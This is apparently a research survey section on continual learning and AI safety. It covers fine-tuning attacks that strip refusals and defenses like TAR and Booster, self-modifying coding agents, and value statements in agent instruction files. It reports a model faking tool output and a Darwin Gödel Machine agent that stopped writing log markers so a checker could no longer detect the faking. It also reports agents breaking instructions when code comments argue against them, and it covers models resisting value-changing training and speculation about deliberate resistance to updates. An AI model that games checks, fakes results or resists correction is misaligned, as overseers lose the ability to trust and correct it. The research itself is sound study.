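Numerical stability, preservation of a disposition, and reflective stability can each hold without the other two. The first means that repeated updates don't make the parameters grow without limit. The second concerns what the network does after the updates, and the third concerns what an agent would choose to keep.

Suppose that a network refuses a dangerous request whenever a memory's response is above 0.5, and that the response starts at 1. The table uses the multipliers from the earlier examples.

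| Case | Are the numbers bounded? | Does the disposition last? | Would the agent choose to keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula multiplies the response by 0.875 | Yes | No, refusals stop at the sixth update | The network makes no such choice |
| A formula multiplies the response by 1.05 | No | Yes, until the number becomes too large to store after about 1,800 updates | The network makes no such choice |
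| An agent would reject any edit to its refusals, but a formula it doesn't control multiplies the response by −1.75 | No | No, refusals stop at the first update | Yes |

The agent in the last row resembles Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which refuses to rewrite its utility function. Its preference does not protect it from updates that happen without its approval. None of the three properties guarantees that a system can keep learning. Utility-driven agents can lose that ability even while their goals stay the same.

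*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) similarly lists instability from feedback and drift from many small adjustments as separate risks. Experiments with real networks support treating them separately, although they measure prediction and task success rather than dispositions such as refusal. In one run by Zhang and colleagues, a number in the network's memory reached about $3 \times 10^{36}$, roughly 1% of the largest number the format can hold. The loss was still normal when training finished, so monitoring it would have missed the problem.

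Larger numbers in a network's memory can accompany better performance. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied networks that did badly on texts longer than those they were trained on. They fixed this by briefly training the networks to start from the final memory of another text. A model trained on 2,000 tokens could then handle 128,000, although the numbers in its memory were larger than the original model's at almost every position. They conclude that the original failed because its memory entered states it had never encountered in training, not because the numbers were large.

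Behavior can also deteriorate while the weights change very little. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, let language models learn from their own output over 128,000 tokens, with a limit on the size of each update. The smallest model's loss on human-written text rose by 3.01 nats compared with a model that read its own output without learning from it, so it gave the correct next token about one-twentieth of the probability on average. When a frozen copy generated the text instead, the learning model's weights moved about 60% further, but the loss rose by only 0.05 nats. The damage came from a feedback loop in which the model's weights shaped the text it later trained on.

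Stable behavior doesn't imply stable weights either. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems* that many settings of a multilayer network can give the same output. For instance, if an output depends on the product of two weights, weights of 1 and 1 give the same result as 100 and 0.01. So even if a network's output on familiar inputs stays constant, its behavior on new ones may change.

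Preserving a network's behavior requires comparing it with what the network did before. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) pulls changing weights back toward an anchor based on their earlier values. In one version, the anchor is a running average of the weights, so the method resists sudden changes but can allow slow drift.

Luo and colleagues test behavior more directly with a method called Settlement, which keeps an update only if the updated model predicts a separate piece of human-written text at least as well as the current model does. On streams of mostly self-generated text, it accepted 22 of 936 updates to the smallest model and prevented nearly all the damage. When the whole stream was human-written, it accepted 89 of 113, so it still allowed learning. In a simulated household, two of the three agents that kept every update completed none of 134 new tasks,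 while agents with a version of Settlement completed 88% to 94%.

Settlement evaluates a successor before adopting it, but the decision follows a fixed rule, so Settlement's success is not evidence of reflective stability. To test for reflective stability, researchers could show a model an update that would weaken one of its dispositions, explain the effect, and let the model decide whether to keep the update.

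## Learners trained not to forget

Settlement protects old behavior with a test that people wrote, and Hope tries to protect old knowledge by updating some of its parts less often. The outer loop can instead train an update rule that protects old skills by itself. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025) trained the 2022 self-referential matrix to learn new tasks without losing earlier ones. Other researchers have used similar training to keep language models refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning (further training on new data), but with much weaker results.

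### A term for the old task

A network that forgets one task while learning another can often do both well if it trains on them together, so limited capacity does not explain most catastrophic forgetting. Irie and colleagues therefore attribute it to the learning algorithm, which reduces the error on the current task without accounting for earlier ones. Their 2025 method, automated continual learning (ACL), includes the requirement to remember in the outer loop's objective, rather than using a handwritten penalty like that of elastic weight consolidation.

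In each training sequence, the network sees labeled images from task A and then from task B. Each task has five categories with 15 images each, and the network updates its matrix after every image. Let $W_A$ be the matrix after task A and $W_{AB}$ the matrix after both tasks. The network then labels a new image from each task, $x_A$ and $x_B$, whose correct labels are $y_A$ and $y_B$. The outer loop minimizes

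$$-\log p(y_A \mid x_A; W_A)\;-\;\log p(y_B \mid x_B; W_{AB})\;-\;\log p(y_A \mid x_A; W_{AB})$$

The first term rewards learning task A, and the second rewards learning task B afterwards. The third tests the matrix on task A again after it has learned task B. Suppose the network at first gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on task A, and then 0.5 on task B. The first two terms add up to 0.80, whether or not the network retains task A. The third term adds 0.11 if the network still gives 0.9 on task A at the end, but 1.61 if it is only guessing among five labels.

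Gradient descent traces the final error on task A back through all the network's own updates to the starting matrix $W_0$. If the updates for task B damage task A, training changes $W_0$ so that the network makes less damaging ones.

The delta rule shows how this can work. If an old answer is stored under the key $a$, an update at another key $k$ changes that answer by

$$\eta\,(v-\bar v)\,(k\cdot a)$$

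where $v-\bar v$ is the difference between the new and old values at $k$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.5 and an overlap $k\cdot a$ of 0.4, a fifth of this difference spills over into the old answer. With an overlap of 0.01, only 0.5% does. A lower learning rate would also protect the old answer, but it would slow the learning of task B, which the second term penalizes. The objective therefore favors keys that keep the two tasks apart. Whether the trained networks really work this way is unclear. Irie and colleagues plotted the changing weights and found them very hard to interpret, partly because one network has 128 matrices to follow.

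The objective is not used after training. The network receives no old images while it learns a new task, and nothing checks whether it has forgotten them, so any protection against forgetting comes from the updates themselves.

### Forgetting with and without the term

The table gives accuracy on the first of two tasks, where random guessing would score 20%. The networks in the last two rows trained on Omniglot and Mini-ImageNet, so MNIST's digits and CIFAR-10's photographs were new to them. FC100 is another set of photographs.

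| Order of tasks | After the second task, no old-task term | After the second task, with the term | First task learned alone, with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, Mini-ImageNet | 22.9% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet, Omniglot | 20.4% | 54.6% | 54.8% |
| FC100, Mini-ImageNet | 21.3% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Mini-ImageNet, FC100 | 21.7% | 53.0% | 59.9% |
| MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 43.7% | 81.5% | 75.4% |
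| CIFAR-10, MNIST | 24.9% | 51.8% | 51.6% |

Without the term, the networks forgot almost everything about the first task in most cases. With it, they lost little or no accuracy when the two tasks looked very different, and about seven percentage points when both tasks used photographs. The larger loss is probably because the tasks use the same five output labels and similar images are easy to confuse. Accuracy on MNIST rose after the network learned CIFAR-10, an improvement that the third term also rewards.

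Irie and colleagues also tracked the old-task error during training without minimizing it. This error rose as the networks became able to learn both kinds of task. In one run, the network could at first learn only Omniglot characters, and it remembered them because it could not yet learn anything that would replace them. At around 2,800 training steps, it began to learn Mini-ImageNet too and started forgetting the characters. Rules that overwrite old content seem easier for gradient descent to find than rules that preserve it, so designers can't expect preservation unless the objective rewards it.

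### Against other methods

Split-MNIST divides the ten digits into five pairs that a network learns one after another. In the easier version, every pair uses the same two labels. In the harder one, the network must choose among all ten digits. None of the methods below stores old examples.

| Method | Same two labels | All ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 63.2% | 19.5% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 58.9% | 19.8% |
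| Learning without Forgetting | 71.0% | 24.2% |
| OML (meta-learned, tuned for this test) | 73.6% | 34.2% |
| GeMCL (meta-learned) | 63.8% | 79.0% |
| ACL, trained on two-task sequences | 72.2% | Not applicable |
| ACL, further trained on five-task sequences | 84.5% | 84.3% |

A network that remembered only the final pair would score near 20% in the last column. The further training used Omniglot characters, so ACL beat the handmade methods without training its starting weights on digits. However, Irie and colleagues used MNIST images to choose which version of the trained network to test. In a separate comparison on the easier task, they got 84.3% when they chose with MNIST images, 81.6% with pictures of clothing, and 75.2% with CIFAR-10 photographs. The last figure is hardly better than OML's, although OML's settings were also tuned on MNIST images. Training on all the digits together gives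 nearly 100%, so even the best ACL network loses a good deal of accuracy by learning them in sequence.

Longer sequences were harder. Each task is tested at the end of its own stage and of every later stage, so the objective has six terms for three tasks and $n(n+1)/2$ for $n$ tasks. The next table shows accuracy after four tasks, one more than any of these networks was trained on.

| Task, in order of learning | No old-task term | Two-task objective | Three-task objective | Three-task objective, task learned alone |
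|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 | 24.6% | 64.3% | 78.9% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 20.6% | 47.5% | 49.2% | 55.3% |
| Digits 5–9 | 38.5% | 32.7% | 45.4% | 76.1% |
| Clothing | 36.1% | 31.2% | 30.1% | 59.2% |

The three-task network remembered more, though it had also trained on an extra dataset. With either objective, the networks retained the early tasks far better than they learned the later ones. Right after the third task, the network without an old-task term labeled digits 5–9 with 56.5% accuracy, compared with 33.7% for the network with the two-task objective. Digits 5–9 reuse the labels of digits 0–4, so a network that retains a label's old meaning has trouble learning a new one. Some of the apparent good memory is a reduced ability to learn, which Wang, Dorchen and Jin also found in agents whose goals stay fixed.

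The trained rule also depends on how long its training sequences were. On pairs of Omniglot characters, where guessing would score 50%, Irie and colleagues report 92.3% accuracy after five tasks, 82.0% after ten and 67.6% after twenty. More data can even lower accuracy. A network trained with five examples per category scored 74.6% on the ten-digit version of Split-MNIST when given five, and 65.5% when given 15.

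Larger components didn't remove these limits. The researchers put self-referential layers on top of a large, frozen, pretrained image network and gave the combined network five tasks with two categories each. Its accuracy was 68.3% on photographs from CIFAR-100 and 61.5% on a sequence of five datasets. Methods that adapt prompts for a pretrained network score above 80% on the full, harder versions of both tests. The ACL network did poorly on some of the tasks even in isolation, so part of the problem was learning rather than forgetting. Its training on Omniglot and Mini-ImageNet had not prepared it for such varied images.

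Training a learner not to forget may not always require an explicit outer loop. In *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner*, Wang, Gupta and MacLellan (2026) train a network on a new task together with generated examples of old ones, and penalize changes to weights that mattered for the old tasks. They show that, close to the old solutions and under several approximations, the combined update points in the same direction as one step of a standard meta-learning method. Their networks relearned old image-generation and robot-control tasks faster than networks trained with the alternative methods. Fast recovery may be good enough for a skill, but a model that stops refusing dangerous requests can do harm before anyone restores the refusals.

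### What a refusal would need

Irie and colleagues tested only image labeling, but the third term could contain any behavior that someone can score. Let $U$ be a series of updates, drawn at random from some range, and $U(\theta)$ the model that results. An objective for refusals might then be

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{use}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{U}\big[L_{\text{learn}}(U(\theta)) + \lambda\, L_{\text{refuse}}(U(\theta))\big]$$

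The first term keeps the model useful before the updates, the second requires it to learn from them, and the third tests its refusals afterwards. The number $\lambda$ sets how much refusals count. Without the second term, the model could satisfy the third by never changing.

If the refusal test $L_{\text{refuse}}$ only checks for a standard apology, a model can learn to produce the apology without connecting it to what makes a request harmful. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares fixed refusals with safety responses written for each prompt, and concludes that fixed ones are easy to learn and easy to overwrite in later fine-tuning. The test therefore needs varied harmful requests and answers that address each one. It also needs harmless requests that the model should still help with, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

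The form of the loss also matters. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks on its weights. When they tried to protect against dangerous knowledge by maximizing the attacker's error, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack but was low for the rest of it, which satisfied the objective but gave almost no protection. Rewarding maximum uncertainty about the dangerous answers worked throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, they used a loss that favors a refusal over a harmful answer.

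Choosing which updates to simulate is harder, since no training run can include every text that a model may later learn from. TAR simulates fine-tuning for 64 steps at a time, and its developers usually tested it with 500 steps. Experiments are needed to show whether protection against the simulated updates extends to the real ones.

ACL trains the starting weights and, through them, the updates that follow. TAR's outer loop can shape only the weights from which the attack starts, because its inner loop is ordinary gradient descent run by the attacker. To save computation, TAR also ignores how the attack's changes depend on those weights. Its objective preserves the model's usefulness before an attack but has no equivalent of $L_{\text{learn}}$, so it doesn't require the model to remain able to learn harmless material.

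### What held and what failed

In the original refusal experiment, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in five ways and then tried to make it comply with harmful requests. On average, 72.5% of the attempts succeeded against the ordinary model and 63.9% against the TAR model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3. It did much better at suppressing knowledge. After 26 kinds of attack, the TAR model answered an average of 35.2% of biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for an unprotected model and 25% for guessing. However, its accuracy on other subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. Protection varied when attacks used unfamiliar learning rates or trained only a small set of added weights.

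Later tests by other groups were less favorable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the settings of nine attacks that made a model most harmful while lowering its score on a knowledge test by no more than 10%. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how well the model's answers served a harmful request. The highest harmfulness score was about 0.76 for the released TAR model, compared with 0.88 for the unprotected one. The protection also reduced the model's knowledge score before any attack, to about 18% of questions answered correctly, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model.

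Another method, Booster, simulates one harmful training step and penalizes the model for learning from it. Against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, a tuned version of Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama model it reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41, and a variant of TAR lowered another Llama model's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full attack, models trained with any version of either method scored 0.82 or higher.

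Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, asked what happens if the attacker simply keeps going. They write the shared idea behind TAR, Booster and similar methods as

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

where $R$ scores the model after a simulated attack. They fine-tuned four models, each with six defenses, on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps at three learning rates. Two of the defenses simulate an attack. One is Booster, and the other is CTRAP, which trains the model to break down on ordinary conversation if someone makes it harmful. All 72 defended runs ended more harmful than they began, by 0.37 on average. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

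One defense, VAA, did hold on one model. It trains against small disturbances of the weights instead of a simulated attack, and it kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout. But the defended model was less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended version. Zloczower and colleagues used one random seed per run and point out that a longer attack might have broken this defense too.

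Refusals held fairly well against updates similar to the simulated ones and mostly failed against longer or stronger ones. ACL has a milder form of the same weakness, since its accuracy fell on sequences longer than those in training. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ACL, because an attacker who holds the weights can choose any data and any optimizer. A company that runs a self-modifying model can ensure that the model always uses the update rule it was trained with, and most of the text the model reads will not be an attack.

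Harmless updates can also weaken refusals, as Hossain and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models on harmless data. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of why. They assume that safety depends on a small number of sensitive directions in the space of weights, and that training on an unrelated task at first moves the weights in other directions. As the weights move, the slope of the new task's loss changes, and it can begin to push them toward a sensitive direction. The drift then grows like the distance covered by an accelerating car, and the damage grows with the square of the drift:

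$$\text{drift} \sim \gamma t^2, \qquad \text{damage} \sim \lambda\,(\gamma t^2)^2 = \lambda\gamma^2 t^4$$

Here $t$ is training time, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the new task bends the path toward the sensitive direction, and $\lambda$ measures how sharply safety falls along that direction. If this law held from 64 steps to 500, the damage would grow by a factor of about 3,700. The law applies only early in training and near the original weights, so that number only illustrates the risk. But the law would explain why a model can look safe throughout a short simulated update and fail later.

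Other methods control the later training directly. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) estimates the safety risk throughout fine-tuning, using either a judge model or the network's internal activity, and restricts the updates when the risk is high. The paper reports that models with 3 to 8 billion parameters stayed safe on both harmless and harmful data while still learning their tasks. *RefusalGuard* (2026) keeps the internal features that produce refusals stable while the rest of the model adapts. These methods work only if whoever runs the training uses them, so they can't protect a model whose weights an attacker has copied. A developer could build one into a self-modifying network, where it would act on every update instead of relying on protection from an earlier stage.

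### Trained in or chosen

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps its utility function because it predicts that a different one would lead to worse results. An ACL network makes no such prediction. It applies the rule that scored well when the outer loop compared outcomes during training, so it could preserve task A perfectly without representing task A as worth keeping.

When an agent that values its goal meets a new kind of update, it can see the danger to that goal and refuse, provided it understands the update well enough. A trained rule protects the old behavior only if the new update resembles those in training closely enough. But the trained rule doesn't need foresight, so it can protect a behavior from updates that the network neither understands nor can reject.

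Training a network to preserve its behavior can obstruct correction, even though the network has no goal of avoiding correction. If a model wrongly refuses to discuss a medicine, an update rule that preserves refusals through all kinds of updates may preserve this one too. Training could include updates from an authorized source that are supposed to change the refusal, which would be a learned version of the designated channel in Hudson's method. The model would then have to distinguish authorized updates from imitations.

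Training a model to preserve old behavior might also teach it to resist change deliberately. The old-task term scores only the behavior that remains after the updates, so it rewards deliberate resistance as much as a rule that separates keys. The small networks in the ACL experiments are very unlikely to resist deliberately, but a capable language model might. Researchers could test for this by changing what the model believes about an update while keeping the training data the same. For example, they could tell it in some runs that they will undo the update before anyone uses the model. A model that resists to protect its future behavior has less reason to resist in those runs, whereas a fixed habit of separating old and new content should work about the same in all runs.

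## Coding agents that revise their own code and values

A system can resist a change on purpose only if it has some idea of what the change would do. Coding agents often do, because they combine a language model with tools for reading, writing and running software. They can read the code and instructions that shape their behavior, predict the effect of an edit and test it. In most experiments so far, however, edits have been kept or discarded based on a test score, and the language model itself has stayed frozen.

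### Tests in place of proofs

The original Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, because a new tool can help in one setup and confuse the agent in another. Their system relies on tests instead. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model and a short Python program. The program gives the model one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round has four steps:

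1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring high scores and few offspring, as it does with hyperagents.
2. The parent examines its own test logs and proposes a new feature, through a procedure that it cannot edit.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

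The new agent doesn't have to outscore its parent. In one run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. A Gödel machine could have accepted them only with a proof that their descendants would make up for the loss.

After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are low by 2026 standards. The model solving the tasks stayed the same, so the gains came from the program around it. For example, the agent learned to replace a single passage in a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original program solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved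 59.5%. With o3-mini, the score rose only from 23% to 33%.

A smaller experiment shows how this kind of selection can go wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes claimed to have used tools it hadn't used if its input was very long. In one case it wrote out a command and a report that six tests had passed, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues used their system to try to fix this. The agent's program added special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. A hidden checker then searched the model's own text for the same markers, which would indicate that the model had faked a tool's output. One agent, from a line of versions that tried fixes such as removing invented results from the output, legitimately scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored 2 after only two edits. It had stopped writing the markers, against its instructions, so the checker could no longer detect faked output.

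The agent could not edit the checker, but the checker depended on a log that the agent's own code produced. A fixed evaluator therefore gives little protection if the system controls the evaluator's input. The edit replaced the markers with a tidier record format, so the code alone doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the check. Selection would have favored the edit either way. Intent, or at least knowledge of the checking code, may have played some part, since agents cheated this way more often when they could see that code.

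Several systems have followed. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This is closer to the original Gödel machine, which also counts the value of later rewrites. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

The hyperagents described earlier address a different weakness. An agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing itself, but getting better at reviewing papers doesn't have this effect. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues report that the Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of 0 on both paper review and robot reward design. It reached 0.590 and 0.348 only after people rewrote its fixed procedure for proposing features. Hyperagents don't need people to do this, and their additions to themselves include a lasting memory. In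 one note, a hyperagent recorded that version 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. According to a later note, the following change overcorrected.

### Values in an instruction file

A test score leaves a coding agent many choices, such as whether to replace an algorithm or only adjust it. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, asked whether a short statement of values would affect those choices. Their agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, improves its own tools and notes as well as a program called a solver. It doesn't edit the software that runs it, so it is self-improving in a weaker sense than the Darwin Gödel Machine.

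The agent works in sessions and keeps nothing between them except the files it has saved. Each session begins with an instruction file that contains its values, a set of fixed rules called invariants, a procedure and a pointer to the task. The procedure is to read the notes from recent sessions, choose the one change that most advances the values, make and test it, record the lesson and save the work. Under the invariants, the agent may not claim that something works before running it, weaken a check to pass it, or leave its workspace. The software restores the values and the invariants from its own copy before every session.

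The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which groups ten values into four broad types. Openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. The researchers used a language model to help draft a statement of about 135 words for each type, then edited the statements. Each statement covers what to do when the task leaves a choice open, what to value ultimately, and how to think about the work. The researchers also included two control groups.

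| Statement | What it contains | Effect on final score, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Prefer bold rewrites and keep several approaches going | +0.38 |
| Conservation | Take the smallest well-tested step and reuse proven methods | −0.27 |
| Enhancement | Beat the standing record and keep control of the tools that did it | +0.08 |
| Transcendence | Write code that people can follow and use only a fair share of resources | −0.16 |
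| Placebo | Off-topic text about rain, birdsong and winter light | −0.06 |
| None | One sentence stating that the agent has no inherent values | Baseline |

The effect is Cliff's delta, which compares runs with a statement to runs in the "none" group:

$$\delta = P(\text{a run with the statement scores higher}) - P(\text{a run without values scores higher})$$

Liang and colleagues ran each version ten times on each of six tasks, with 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes per run. The tasks were a contest problem from ALE-Bench, packing circles into a square, matching product records, playing the number game 2048, finding formulas that fit data, and playing a hard form of Tetris. In the ALE-Bench problem, the solver draws a polygon that should enclose many mackerel and few sardines. A separate program scored every solver on data the agent had never seen.

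Openness and conservation differed most, with a delta of 0.58, which means an openness run would beat a conservation run about 79% of the time. On ALE-Bench, every openness run beat every conservation run, and the openness runs averaged 571,927, above the human contest winner's 566,997. The effects were less consistent on individual tasks. Six of the 30 comparisons with the "none" group were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce one or two. In one of the six, the placebo lowered scores on 2048, so irrelevant text may also have some effect.

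The solvers differed in design as well as score. In the Tetris task, openness solvers averaged 402 lines of code and conservation solvers 197. On ALE-Bench, every conservation solver built its polygon from columns, while every openness solver used a more general search. Values had less effect when the agent had fewer choices. In the 2048 task, when the researchers kept the game engine unchanged and let the agent adjust only its settings, the spread between the groups' average scores fell from 1.81 standard deviations to 0.70.

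These effects also depended on the wording and the model. Rewriting the openness statement as a list of duties lowered its ALE-Bench score to 559,659, though the new version was also longer. With Claude Haiku, a smaller model, openness had almost no advantage over conservation. The file therefore influences a model that already has its own tendencies and has to interpret the text, so it doesn't work like an explicit utility function.

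### When the agent may edit its values

In a further test on ALE-Bench, the agent could revise its values in each session and pass the revised values to the next, while the invariants stayed fixed. The table shows average final scores over ten runs.

| Starting statement | Values fixed | Values editable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| Enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
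| Transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |

The gap between the highest and lowest averages was about 60,000 points with fixed values and about 20,000 with editable ones. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant. In a preliminary reading, most of the revised statements had become highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

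This could be drift, adaptation to the task or a loss of content. The agent wrote each of these revisions itself, so no single one counts as drift, but the combined result might. The agent did not remember earlier sessions, and the rules barred it from reading the stored history of its files. A statement could therefore have changed a lot over 15 small steps without the agent choosing the overall change in any session.

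Scores rose for conservation, but the average over all six groups fell from about 548,300 to 546,300. The average should have risen if the agents had adapted their values to the task. Task-specific values may have helped on the practice cases that the agent could see, but they did not help overall on the hidden cases, which were the ones that counted.

Loss of content fits the numbers better. The openness group scored about 21,700 points above the "none" group with fixed values, but only 4,900 above with editable values. The conservation group's deficit shrank from about 38,700 points to 15,500. A general preference for bold changes may have little influence once it is one line among many about polygons. But the score measures values only indirectly, because agents with different values can write equally good solvers. ALE-Bench was also the task on which openness and conservation had differed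 most, so repeating the experiment would probably have shown a somewhat smaller gap even with fixed values.

A better test, which Liang and colleagues did not run, would give the revised statements to new agents working on a different task. The original content would have survived the editing if these agents still built noticeably different solvers, and would probably have been lost if they all built much the same one.

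The statements also differ in how much reason they give an agent to keep them. An agent that took the openness statement seriously might rewrite the statement too, because it describes "good enough" as a failure and transformation as valuable for its own sake. The conservation statement looks more reflectively stable because it calls for leaving alone whatever already works. The results weakly support this. Conservation kept about 40% of its effect on the score and openness about 22%, but with ten runs per group the difference could easily be chance.

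### Instructions that give way

Coding agents read comments in the code as well as their instruction file. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* tested how agents using GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok Code Fast 1 behave when those comments contain arguments against a fixed instruction. Each agent had to complete 12 programming requests in random order while following an instruction to put one value ahead of another. The value pairs were useful data and privacy, convenience and security, and efficiency and security. The comments ranged from a friendly tip by a fellow programmer to a notice about legal penalties. Each experiment had ten runs.

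GPT-5 mini changed most. One of its instructions was to save time by skipping a repeated security check. When the comments argued for security, it broke this instruction more and more often, and by the ninth request in every run. The rise was the same, from 0 to 100%, when counting only violations that a language model classified as deliberate. Another instruction, given to the agents, was to pass on full user records without anonymizing them. GPT-5 mini followed it when there was no pressure and almost always broke it when comments argued for privacy. The order of requests was random, so harder requests at the end cannot explain the increases.

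Instructions that favored security held up much better against comments that argued for convenience or efficiency. Instructions to protect privacy were less resistant. Under pressure, Grok Code Fast 1 broke its privacy instruction, and its messages to the user stated that it was exporting records without anonymizing them. An instruction can therefore fail under pressure even when it protects people, and its resistance seems to depend on the particular model's existing preferences.

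The evidence is limited because the models are small or old by current standards, the programs were short, and the instructions forced an artificial choice between two options. The models also sometimes violated instructions without pressure, especially the instruction to favor convenience, and these violations may have been mistakes.

Removing the comments might have restored the original behavior. But an agent that could edit its instruction file might copy a comment's argument into it, turning a temporary lapse into a rule for later sessions. Anyone who could add comments to the code would then have a way to change the agent's written values. In separate experiments, some language models have acted to keep their existing values after learning that upcoming training would change them.

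### Would reflection simplify an agent's values?

An agent might also revise its values by thinking about them. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent can come to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. A person may begin with moral intuitions about honesty, fairness and kindness, and later decide that these matter only because they increase welfare. Physicists similarly came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity.

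Ngo sees this as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, meaning the preservation of existing values and goals. The danger is that a simpler value can turn the ones it came from into mere means. Someone who valued honesty for itself and then becomes a utilitarian might value it only when it is useful, and start lying when it isn't. An AI that values emotional connection with people and wants to appear trustworthy might combine the two into a desire for influence over people. Its behavior could stay the same for a long time, because honesty would still be a good way to gain influence.

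A commenter asked why an agent would ever replace its values with a simple principle that generates them. If the agent values X, Y and Z for their own sake, and the principle W generates all three, it gains nothing by caring about W instead. It can use W as a shortcut for planning and keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. An agent reasons this way if it scores the future by its current utility function.

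Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to settle conflicts between them, whereas a simpler system gives an answer. The commenter thought that an agent could just add its values together. A made-up case shows where they disagree. Suppose that telling a painful truth scores 1 for honesty and 0.2 for kindness, while a lie scores 0 and 0.7. If kindness has weight $w$ relative to honesty, the agent should tell the truth when

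$$1 + 0.2w > 0.7w$$

which means when $w$ is less than 2. If the agent already has a weight, adding up its values settles the matter. If it has none, the sum is undefined until it chooses one. But choosing a weight leaves both values in place, so a conflict by itself doesn't force the agent to replace them with something simpler. It could also add an exception for this kind of case, or follow whichever value seems stronger at the moment, as people often do.

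Ngo accepts that the idea is speculative and also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. For example, an AI that wants resources in general may end up wanting only money if money is the only resource in its training settings. The revised statements in the ALE-Bench experiment look more like concretization, since they became more specific. They also became longer, so the agents were not simplifying their values in either way. However, the agents had a task to finish, and nobody asked them to resolve conflicts between their values.

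Researchers also disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals at all. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) expects them to, while acknowledging that several other researchers do not. It argues that reconsidering a plan often means asking whether one of its subgoals is worth pursuing, so any capable agent will learn to question goals. Whether it would go on to question its highest goals is less clear, but the post lists several things that could prompt it:

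- Its goals conflict, as when being helpful would mean causing harm.
- Its developers ask it to reflect. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, for instance, expresses the hope that Claude will endorse its values after careful reflection.
- It meets a situation in which people have no clear preferences for it to follow.
- It changes its view of the world. The philosopher Derek Parfit came to think that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, and concluded that caring greatly about one's own future but not about other people makes little sense.

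Herd, in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, considers it obvious that a generally intelligent system would reason about its goals. Lucassen and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require the ability to step back from the current approach, and note that most alignment work doesn't try to produce values that stay stable under reflection. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, one participant argues that context-dependent goals become unstable once an agent reflects on them, and the other disagrees. Present coding agents are a good test of whether such goals are unstable, because they pursue whatever goal their instructions contain. The ALE-Bench experiment shows that such an agent will rewrite a statement of its values when it has permission, but not that it reflected on whether those values were right.

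### What lasting memory adds

Until recently, whatever a language model concluded about its values was lost when the conversation ended. An agent with lasting memory can save the conclusion and begin its next task from there. If many copies of the agent share one memory, one copy's conclusion can spread to the rest. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that reflection will therefore have far greater consequences in such agents, even if they reflect no more often.

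When an agent's memory is a text file, people can read it, compare it with earlier versions and delete a troubling entry, as they could with the notes that hyperagents kept. A change in a network's weights is usually much harder to interpret. But text is also easy to copy, which is a disadvantage. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, it can start other agents with the same files without access to the model's weights.

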